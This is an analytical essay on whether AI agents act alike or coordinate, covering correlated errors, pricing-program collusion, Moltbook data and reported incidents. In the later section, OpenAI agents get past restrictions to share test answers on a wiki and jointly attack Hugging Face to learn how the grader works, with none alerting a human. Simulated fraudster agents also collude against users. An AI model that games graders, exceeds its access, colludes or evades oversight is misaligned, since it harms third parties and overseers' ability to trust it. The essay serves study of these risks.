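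*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models forecasting 568 questions. This figure is a poor guide to shared mistakes because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Under that definition, three forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1.

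The causes are still uncertain. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company, and a common method of training on preferences did not reproduce the effect in smaller models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared patterns in text from 38 models. After correction for chance, the pairs with the most different patterns shared about half as much failure as the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons of agents should cover instructions, memory and tools as well as the model, although they tested models without these.

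None of these correlations can directly replace the 0.1 in the example. The tests gave every model the same questions, but agents mostly read different inboxes and do different jobs, so their failures should usually be less alike. However, a faulty update or a widely read post would give them the same input. Agents on one platform may also share a model and its default instructions, which would give them more in common than the models in these tests.

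Small errors can do harm when many agents share them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what their owners want. In a large market, these mistakes cancel out if they are independent and unbiased. But if the agents all favour the same marketplace, prices there stop reflecting what buyers want, even though the agents never agreed to favour it.

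### When the same choice pays for many people

Many agents can also act alike because the people using them face the same costs and rewards. Suppose a scam earns $200 once in every 100,000 messages, or $0.002 per message on average. It is profitable only if sending a message costs less than that. At $0.003 a message, the scammer loses $100 on every 100,000 messages. If a cheaper model lowers the cost to $0.001, the scammer makes $100 on the same number.

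When the price falls below the break-even cost, the scam becomes profitable for every scammer with similar figures. Hundreds might start in the same week, sending similar messages written by the same cheap model, and look like one gang. In the independence test, the price belongs in C. The scammers may still affect one another, since people who have seen the trick many times are harder to fool. If only one message in 200,000 succeeds, the break-even cost drops to $0.001 and some scammers will give up, again without coordinating.

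Honest owners can cause harm in the same way when the losses fall on someone else. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later and cancel the rest. This helps one diner, but if thousands do it, restaurants will turn people away and then have empty tables. The investor whose agent kept checking Resy for tables had a similar incentive.

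The same applies to safety settings. Suppose an owner saves time worth $20 a month by turning off approval requests, but the agent's additional mistakes cost the owner $5 and other people $40 a month on average. The owner is $15 better off, so the choice makes sense to them, but everyone together is $25 worse off. If 10,000 owners make that choice, the net loss is $250,000 a month.

Companies that build agents can face a similar problem. Suppose two firms would split a $100 million market equally if they released their agents at the same time, but a firm that released a month before its rival would take $80 million. Each firm then gains $30 million by skipping the last month of testing, whatever its rival does. If skipping it adds $10 million to the firm's own expected losses and $60 million to other people's, both firms will still release early. Each ends up with $40 million instead of the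 $50 million it would have made if both had waited, and outsiders bear most of the harm. Hammond and colleagues would class this as a conflict between the firms, even if the agents they sell never interact.

Hadfield and Koh expect market forces to influence which agents companies build and when they release them. They suggest that a developer could profit by selling firms a pricing agent that does well because it helps competitors keep prices high.

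### The hard case of pricing programs

Suppose the only two petrol stations in a town let programs set their prices. Both prices rise and stay high, though the programs have never exchanged a message. A rise in the cost of oil could explain this, since it would affect both stations. But each program also has access to the other's price, and may have learned that when it cuts its own price, the other quickly does the same and both stations make less profit.

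*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as prices above the competitive level that algorithms produce without anyone having designed them to collude. Because this definition is based on the result, it leaves open whether the algorithms coordinated.

Pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28 per cent in areas with two competing stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds, from the same research, that margins rose only after both competitors had adopted the software. If the software simply set higher prices, a single adopter's margins should have risen too, so the result suggests that the programs were responding to each other. However, they were not language models, and stations chose for themselves whether to adopt the software.

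Laboratory markets allow a cleaner comparison. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and set prices over many rounds. It compares those prices with the competitive level, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price in a single round.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
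| Two agents told to value only immediate profit | About 0% |
| Two agents told to value long-term profit | 22% |
| Two long-term agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three long-term agents | 36% |
| Five long-term agents | 3% |

Restricting one seller's view of its rival's past prices, which partly cuts contact between them, removed about two thirds of the price increase. A shared model alone therefore doesn't explain the high prices. The agents' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding price wars, but Keppo and colleagues warn that neither the prices nor this reasoning shows how the model reached its decisions.

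In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) also found that the set-up made a large difference. Agents that chose one price each round and saw an unsummarised record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

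High prices could also persist without any strategy. Hadfield and Koh describe research on simpler learning programs that stop trying low prices too early and never find that a price cut would raise profits. Two programs could each make this mistake without responding to the other.

Copies of one model might also settle on the same price through a common cause, because it seems the obvious choice to each of them, but this is less reliable than it sounds. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents playing simple cooperative games treated their own convention as the natural one, and most failures came from mismatched assumptions. Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse.

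The German and laboratory results suggest that pricing programs respond to each other, which is part of what coordination requires. A shared aim is harder to establish, because each program works to increase its own seller's profit. One test would be to force one program to cut its price for a day. If the other punished it with a price cut of its own, then returned to the high price once its rival did, that would be much better evidence of coordination than two high prices, because a program caught in a learning trap would not be expected to punish a rival's cut.

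## What the records of Moltbook show about coordination

Moltbook's public records show what agents posted, when they posted it and who replied to whom, but not owners' instructions, models' prompts or private messages. The records contain good evidence that some owners ran groups of accounts and that shared instructions and rewards made many agents act alike, but much less evidence that separately owned agents organised themselves. The best-known method for telling agents from humans is also weak.

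### Telling agents from humans by their timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li reasons that an agent that wakes on a timer, called a heartbeat, should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measures regularity with a variation score, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

If an account's four posts are separated by gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours, the average gap is 4 hours. The gaps differ from that average by 3, 3 and 6 hours. The average squared difference is (9 + 9 + 36) / 3 = 18, so the standard deviation is the square root of 18, or about 4.24 hours. Dividing this by the 4-hour average gives a score of about 1.06. Three equal gaps of any length would score 0.

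Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents between 27 January and 10 February 2026. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts Li required. Of these, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and 29.9 per cent were unclear. The accounts that looked human-influenced are therefore just under a tenth of all the agents in the data.

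A timer determines when an agent checks Moltbook, but the agent decides whether to post. If it posts at each check with probability p, regardless of what it did before, its variation score will be about √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks scores about 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them scores about 0.95. Li's method would classify both as unclear, although no human intervened. To score below 0.5, such an agent would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks.

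Changes in settings can make an agent look even less regular. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compares archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and reports that the site changed the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers. An agent that posted at every check for two days on the old timer and five days on the new one would have 12 gaps of four hours and 240 of 30 minutes, for a score of about 1.12. Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

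Scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their 40-day dataset, counting both posts and comments. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, yet their median gaps between actions were under four minutes. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. These accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which raises the variation score.

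Regular timing doesn't prove that an account is autonomous, since a person can write posts in advance and have a script publish them at fixed times. The accounts that Li calls autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour timer allows only six checks a day. Many of these accounts were probably running on a faster timer or an ordinary script.

Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the content of the posts, such as advertising, language about completing a task, and forced talk about being an AI. These signs were almost unrelated to timing (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), and so were the characteristics of the owners' X accounts. Li concludes that each measure captures a different kind of human involvement, but the results are also consistent with one or more of the measures not capturing human involvement at all.

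Zhang and colleagues found that activity on the site peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. However, autonomous agents running on laptops could produce the same pattern, because they stop when their owners close the lid for the night.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li relies mainly on a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that works somewhat like a planned test, because the other signals did not support the timing method. After the database leak, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to restore access. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to confirm that human-operated accounts returned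 first.

The order in which agents returned may instead reflect how closely their owners were watching. An attentive owner could restore a fully autonomous agent within minutes, while an owner who dictated every post might not notice the restart for days.

The shutdown also raised the scores of accounts that posted both before and after it. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second, so the long break remained in the calculation. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for nine days, except for one 44-hour break, would score about 1.13 and count as human-influenced. An account that resumed posting soon after the restart would have such a break in its record, so the 87.7 per cent figure may partly result from the method.

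Li's figures for shorter periods fit this explanation. From 30 January to 2 February, which includes the shutdown, 9.2 per cent of active accounts looked autonomous, compared with 47.9 per cent from 3 to 6 February and 39.3 per cent from 7 to 10 February. Both later figures are more than twice the 15.3 per cent for the full fortnight. But accounts also have less time to change their habits in a short period, so the shutdown may not explain the whole difference.

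Li interprets the rise to 47.9 per cent as a sign that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their human operators did. This interpretation contradicts the claim that human-operated accounts returned first.

Li's dates for the shutdown are also inconsistent with its stated length of 44 hours. They run from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. A 44-hour shutdown would have ended on 2 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) counts 19,753 active agents that day, and Li's own data include comments from it. If the site did return on 2 February, the "first six hours" that Li analysed began about a day late and provide little evidence of who came back first.

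Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

These problems also weaken Li's conclusion that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li searched for the earliest post on each of six themes, but could score the timing of only four of the first posters. Since only 15.3 per cent of classifiable accounts looked autonomous, there is about an even chance that four accounts chosen at random would include none that did.

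Li also compared each theme's frequency before and after the shutdown. Anti-human content fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts, which Li treats as evidence that humans had been keeping it going. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own suggestions for posts, also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent. That was a steeper drop than for posts about consciousness or Crustafarianism, the site's lobster-themed religion. A theme could evidently fade after the restart even if humans had not written it.

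### Groups of accounts under one owner

The evidence for puppet clusters is better. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32 per cent of those Li collected up to 5 February. On the 877 posts where two or more of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of their activity took place on 5 February.

Li attributes the four accounts to one operator, and the timing suggests one program working through a list of posts. The comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, so Li also allows for several operators or deliberately varied prompts. None of these explanations requires the four accounts to have discussed anything with one another.

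Li reports that the four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1 to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened, but does not say what the intervention was. At the same time, Li switched from collecting comments exhaustively, which continued up to 5 February, to collecting them mainly from posts with many comments. The four accounts mostly targeted posts with fewer than ten upvotes, so the later sample could have missed much of their activity. Li and colleagues counted 166,624 comments from EnronEnjoyer alone by 8 February, compared with 46,074 in Li's data. The accounts may well have stopped, but the drop to 0.5 per cent is not a reliable measure of how far their activity fell.

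Zhang and colleagues searched the whole site for four signs of shared control: identical posts or comments, activity at the same times, names that differed only by a number, and agents that replied to themselves. They found at least one sign in 3,734 of 27,270 agents, or 13.7 per cent.

In one analysis of Moltbook's records, the day was divided into ten-minute windows, and each pair of agents was scored by how often both were active, as a share of the windows in which at least one was. One pair was active together in 61 of 64 windows, or 95.3 per cent, and 160 pairs scored above 50 per cent. This overlap may indicate coordination, but two unrelated agents on the same timer could also be active together repeatedly.

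The other signs vary in strength. The name coalition_node_ had 141 numbered versions, which is hard to explain without a common owner. An agent replying to itself, however, is not evidence of who owns any other agent. The most repeated post, an instruction for creating a token called CLAW, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Those accounts might have shared an owner, or separate owners might have copied the text because the token system required it. Only 20 agents showed three or more of the signs.

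Other estimates of shared ownership differ enormously.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked database | Owners of 1.5 million registered agents | About 17,000 |
| Li | Agents in groups of at least three with the same base name | 31.0% of 22,020 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents with at least one sign of shared control | 13.7% of 27,270 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | X accounts linked to more than one agent | 8 of 106,916 |

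Li's figure is probably too high as a measure of shared ownership, because one of the largest groups consisted of 125 agents with variations on the name "Gpt", which many people might choose independently.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from the last row that Moltbook had no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and the accounts they examined had a median of zero followers, while 98.8 per cent still had the default profile picture. If Moltbook required a separate X account for each agent, many agents run by one person would look just like agents with independent owners. The leaked database is more direct evidence of ownership, although many of the agents in it may never have posted.

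### Many replies and little influence

Agents on Moltbook seldom returned each other's replies, though agents that organise themselves on a public forum should at least respond to one another. Zhang and colleagues examined 148,273 reply links from one agent to another and found that 4.1 per cent were reciprocal. Li found 1.1 per cent, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 per cent. For comparison, an earlier study cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 22 per cent of follower relationships on Twitter were mutual.

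Missing comments can lower these figures, because researchers can see a mutual exchange only if they collected the replies in both directions. Li had 11.6 per cent of the site's comments, but Zerhoudi and colleagues had 6.7 million and still found little mutual exchange.

Conversations were also shallow. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, and about half were exact copies of other comments. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found the same flat structure in a separate collection of 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days. Among posts that received comments, the median time to the first comment was 34 seconds.

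This makes long public negotiations between agents unlikely, but it does not rule out coordination. Agents could follow a leader that never replied, read each other's posts without responding, or send private messages. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents fetched from Moltbook also had no step for checking replies to their own posts. Many agents may never have seen those replies.

Li and colleagues tested whether commenting on another agent's post changed what an agent wrote afterwards. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then compared up to 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment with up to 20 it wrote after. If the other agent's post had influenced the commenter, the later posts should have been closer to it in meaning. On average they were no closer, and the results largely matched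 those for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learned from votes. They split each agent's posts into groups of ten and found that the next ten were no more similar to the agent's most popular recent posts than to its least popular ones. Shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same result. They call this pattern "interaction without influence".

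Researchers published 45 posts on Moltbook asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The site had no widely recognised leaders, or at least none that agents would name when asked.

These tests measure changes in the subject and wording of later posts, so they would miss an agent that followed a harmful link, upvoted a post on request or handed over a password but kept writing about the same things. Li and colleagues also removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. That is reasonable for a study of conversation, but it excludes some of the clearest examples of agents acting alike.

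Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach a different conclusion about rewards, reporting that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. They treated it as a sign of encouragement if more than half of an agent's posts came after that one. But if early posts tended to get more votes because there was less competition, most of an agent's posts would come after its most upvoted one even if votes had no effect. The tests by Li and colleagues are stronger because they compare the results with shuffled votes, although they cover what agents wrote, not how often they posted.

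### What changed when the site rewrote its instructions

Moltbook's agents regularly fetched instructions from the site, so a change to one file could alter the behaviour of thousands of agents that had no contact with each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes from 41 archived copies of the instruction files, and generally compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after.

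| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Checks every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
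| 25 February | Puzzles before posting, looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, including advice not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The most striking result is the 88 per cent fall in new agents' first-day activity, which came almost entirely from actions other than posting. Average first-day posts only fell from 3.78 to 3.57. That is still above the new limit of three, so either the site did not enforce the limit strictly or the study counted the first day differently. The number of new agents also nearly tripled. If many of them had joined only to publish a few posts, average activity would have fallen even without the rule change.

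The effect of the cryptocurrency ban is less clear than the 83 per cent drop in cryptocurrency posts suggests. Their share of posts in the general forum fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, so other posts there must have fallen by about 79 per cent. Most of the decline therefore affected the whole forum. The written limit on comments did not stop four accounts from leaving tens of thousands of them when it had been in the instructions for five days.

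Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents follow explicit steps and ignore general advice. Changes in agents' behaviour after the new checklist of about 1 March only partly support this. The checklist included an instruction to upvote comments they enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. It also listed answering replies as the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The data cover only four days after the first archived copy of this checklist, so a slower effect could have followed.

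Despite these weaknesses, the study shows how a common cause can look like a collective choice. Every sample post in Moltbook's instructions used "general" as its destination, and the general forum held 63.4 per cent of all posts. A newcomer who saw only the posts might have thought that agents had agreed to gather there.

Rewards could likewise lead many agents to act alike. On 9 February, according to Feng and colleagues, agents published 356,389 posts in the format of mbc-20, a system for trading tokens through Moltbook posts, which made up 96 per cent of the day's posts. If a post could earn tokens, each owner had a reason to send an agent whatever the others did, so the number of posts alone doesn't establish coordination. Li and colleagues describe the token craze as evidence that agents can coordinate quickly when the site links their actions to incentives, but showing this would require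 records of agents changing when or how much they minted because of other agents' messages, in pursuit of a shared goal.

### Signs of agents acting together

Some agents objected to what others were doing. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and found language that might prompt an action in 18.4 per cent of the posts. Replies to these posts were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts. Most replies were neutral, and very few were hostile.

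Manik and Wang identified both the instructions and the warnings by keywords. A post could qualify by including a word as common as "do" or "use", so many of the 18.4 per cent were probably harmless. The researchers also could not see whether any agent carried out an instruction or held back because of a warning. Among replies to posts that Zhang and colleagues classed as attacks, 7.5 per cent were defensive, 4.9 per cent were compliant, and 17 per cent discussed the attack philosophically.

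Feng and colleagues found a similar reaction to the token posts. In forums unrelated to tokens, they identified 886 posts discussing the flood of token posts, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from forums that the token posts had not reached. The researchers interpret this as agents enforcing shared norms across communities. That is possible, but agents with similar training could also object to the same spam independently.

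The warnings would count as coordination only if they changed what other agents did and served an aim the agents shared. Researchers could test the first condition by publishing many copies of a harmless but suspicious instruction, adding a warning to half of them, and counting how many agents obeyed each version. Agents might show a shared aim by dividing up the work of checking posts or agreeing to downvote the worst ones. The voting records show little sign of such an agreement. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts and more than 3.1 million upvotes.

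Proposals for private languages are harder to dismiss on the basis of timing than the other viral themes. Li could not score the timing of the first account to raise the subject, although the most famous screenshots had links to people marketing messaging apps. The theme also declined less than any other after the shutdown, from 0.75 to 0.48 per cent of posts. Li classes its origin as mixed. However, the search terms included "AI-to-AI" and "communicating in", so some of these posts may have been unrelated to secrecy.

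To go beyond a proposal and coordinate, at least two agents would have to agree on a code, use it, and act on information they could have obtained only by decoding a message. Li and colleagues found that agents' writing drifted in unrelated directions, which makes a language shared across the site unlikely. But a code used by only five agents would hardly affect the averages behind this finding.

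Some agents also discussed how to work together to attack computer systems. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted 587 security-related entries by meaning, and 206 of them formed clear groups. Of those, 122 concerned the design of attack systems made up of several agents, including how to limit each agent's powers and check its work. These entries are more specific than a slogan about overthrowing humanity, but the agents may have been imitating human discussions of such designs. To establish coordination, the records would need to show separate agents accepting roles in a plan and then carrying them out.

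The most direct evidence of cooperation is a 6.7 per cent success rate on cooperative tasks, reported in *Molt Dynamics*, Yee and Sharma's study of Moltbook. Ruan (2026), who cites the figure in *Governance by Design*, describes it as modest but statistically detectable. *Molt Dynamics* also reports that agents took on specialised roles and developed norms.

A success rate of roughly one in 15 could still be important if the agents succeeded because they worked together, but several agents trying separately also have a better chance than one. For example, if each of five agents has a 1.4 per cent chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 6.8 per cent of the time. The task results would count as coordination if separately owned agents used each other's contributions towards a common goal, and if their success rate fell when they could no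 longer see those contributions.

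## Cases and experiments in which agents did coordinate

Twice in 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged information, changed what they were doing because of it, and pursued shared aims. The records of Moltbook barely show this kind of coordination. Both times, the agents got past restrictions that should have kept them from contacting one another. OpenAI ran all of the agents but had set them to work separately, and no person told them to organise.

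### Shared answers on a dormant wiki

In the first incident, agents made roughly 17,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), a research group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published its findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

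The agents were doing research tasks on the web, apparently under time limits. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, concludes from their messages that they left each other answers to finish in time. They began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. By 19 June, agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". One agent posted a notice saying where to look if the original page disappeared. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst at the start of July.

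The backups are the best evidence of coordination on the wiki. An agent can copy an answer regardless of who posted it, but the notice about the backup makes sense only if its author expected other agents to look for the page.

A common cause may still explain how so many agents ended up on the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training could have taught the model to look there, in which case new agents would not have needed to hear about the wiki from others, though they would still have needed it to get the answers.

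The edits appeared under more than 3,700 names. That figure is not a reliable count of agents, though it is often used as one. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, a comparison of the two incidents, Simon (2026) of Microsoft Security points out that the agents chose the names themselves and nothing verified them, so one agent could have used several names, or several agents the same one. Simon found no documented hierarchy on the wiki and no agent that gave up its own task for the others. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers later found traces of similar activity elsewhere, from before and after the period they had first studied.

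### The attack on Hugging Face

The second incident was larger and is better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

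These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning.

An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the message board by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks all needed a way to pass without solving them.

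The agents already knew how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the grader would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. Most joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents divided the work, and some came to direct others. About ten hours after the board opened, its founder met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and sent it a file of notes. The newcomer, which called itself PHASEONE[big], split the problem into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received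 work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents directed most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, using words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, a shared file disappeared while the agent that owned it was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write to the file. The teammate checked how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and held back from making changes itself. Sharing the same model cannot explain this behavior without contact between the agents, because each was adjusting to what another had done or might do.

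Some agents risked ending their own runs to help the others. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot use anything it then learns about the grading. Several agents arranged for this information to reach the board, where other agents could use it. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments. One agent with a very large budget hesitated because it might lose its own chance to pass, but agreed after others urged it to.

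These sacrifices may have been smaller than they seem. Many of the agents that volunteered believed they had already ruined their chances, because the record of their work showed that they had seen an answer obtained by cheating.

Most of the agents joined the attack to pass the test, and the board let them work on it together. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

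### Refusals, quarrels and doubts about the record

Some agents refused to take part, including one that judged the activity malicious and others, quoted by OpenAI, that turned away after reading the board. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But such objections rarely had much effect. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

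The agents also interfered with each other. OpenAI reproduces a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a queue and ignored requests to pause. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when none of them had answered.

Agents may have developed some shared habits independently. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first. The earliest case the investigators could identify of one agent copying the idea from another came about eight hours after that. Copies of one model faced with the same cluttered board may well invent the same solution, so a widespread convention is weaker evidence of contact than it looks.

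The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that the analysis agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. These problems matter most for judgements about motives, such as the classification of the 100 agents, which the investigators did not check in detail. The message counts are less vulnerable because they come from stored entries on the board, though software sorted those too. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

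Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. This is a judgement, since nobody repeated the test without the board. The Tampere researchers did run a comparison of this kind in their own experiment, by giving each agent private storage.

### What differs on a consumer platform

Both incidents happened during OpenAI's own training or testing. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Some ran for days, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. These conditions are very different from those of an OpenClaw agent that checks its owner's email every half hour.

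OpenAI believes that the unauthorised contact resulted from training in which models were allowed to cooperate. If so, this training gave the agents a shared tendency to communicate with each other, although the messages then influenced what they did. Models sold to the public could have the same tendency. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, was already publicly available.

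OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is good evidence that the set-up affects break-ins, but weaker evidence about coordination, because agents could still exchange messages without breaking into anything.

### A simulation of organised fraud

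In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that worked together to commit fraud. They simulated a social network of 110 agents, 10 of them fraudsters and 100 ordinary users. The fraudsters posted scams such as fake investments and prizes, then sent private messages to win users' trust and ask for money. They could recognise one another's posts and plan in private, for example by agreeing to pose as ordinary users in the comments.

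The researchers told each fraudster agent in its prompt that it belonged to a malicious group and should earn as much money as possible through fraud. This came close to ordering the agents to cooperate, but each could decide whether and how to work with the others. The experiment therefore shows what agents do when given a shared criminal aim, but provides little evidence about whether they would form one themselves.

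Ren and colleagues tested 16 models as fraudsters. The ordinary users always ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model.

| Fraudsters' model | Ordinary users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 17% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
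| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0.0% |

More capable models generally stole from more users, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every group in the table was free to collude, so the table compares models and does not show how much collusion added to the fraud.

Refusals offered little protection. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of the other models, refused only 0.3 per cent of the time. Warnings added to private chats did not reliably help, because the fraudsters adapted to them. Those running DeepSeek-V3 defrauded people more successfully with the warnings in place. Ren and colleagues also propose using language models to find and block suspected fraudsters, and encouraging ordinary users to tell each other about scams.

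No real person lost money in the simulation. The victims were copies of a single model, so a trick that fooled one could fool many, whereas human users would probably vary more.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which groups of agents succeeded at some joint tasks and failed badly at others. In the most successful test, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and were told to review each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents searching separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

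The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents found 3.2, but this overstates the group's advantage because about half of its flaws were in parts of the projects where the separate agents had not been told to look. Without those, the group's rate falls to roughly 5, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. The group also benefited from specialisation, as its members built tools and concentrated on particular kinds of flaw.

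Groups did much worse when their members depended on one another's work. Anthropic asked them to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and every version was bad. Telling agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted.

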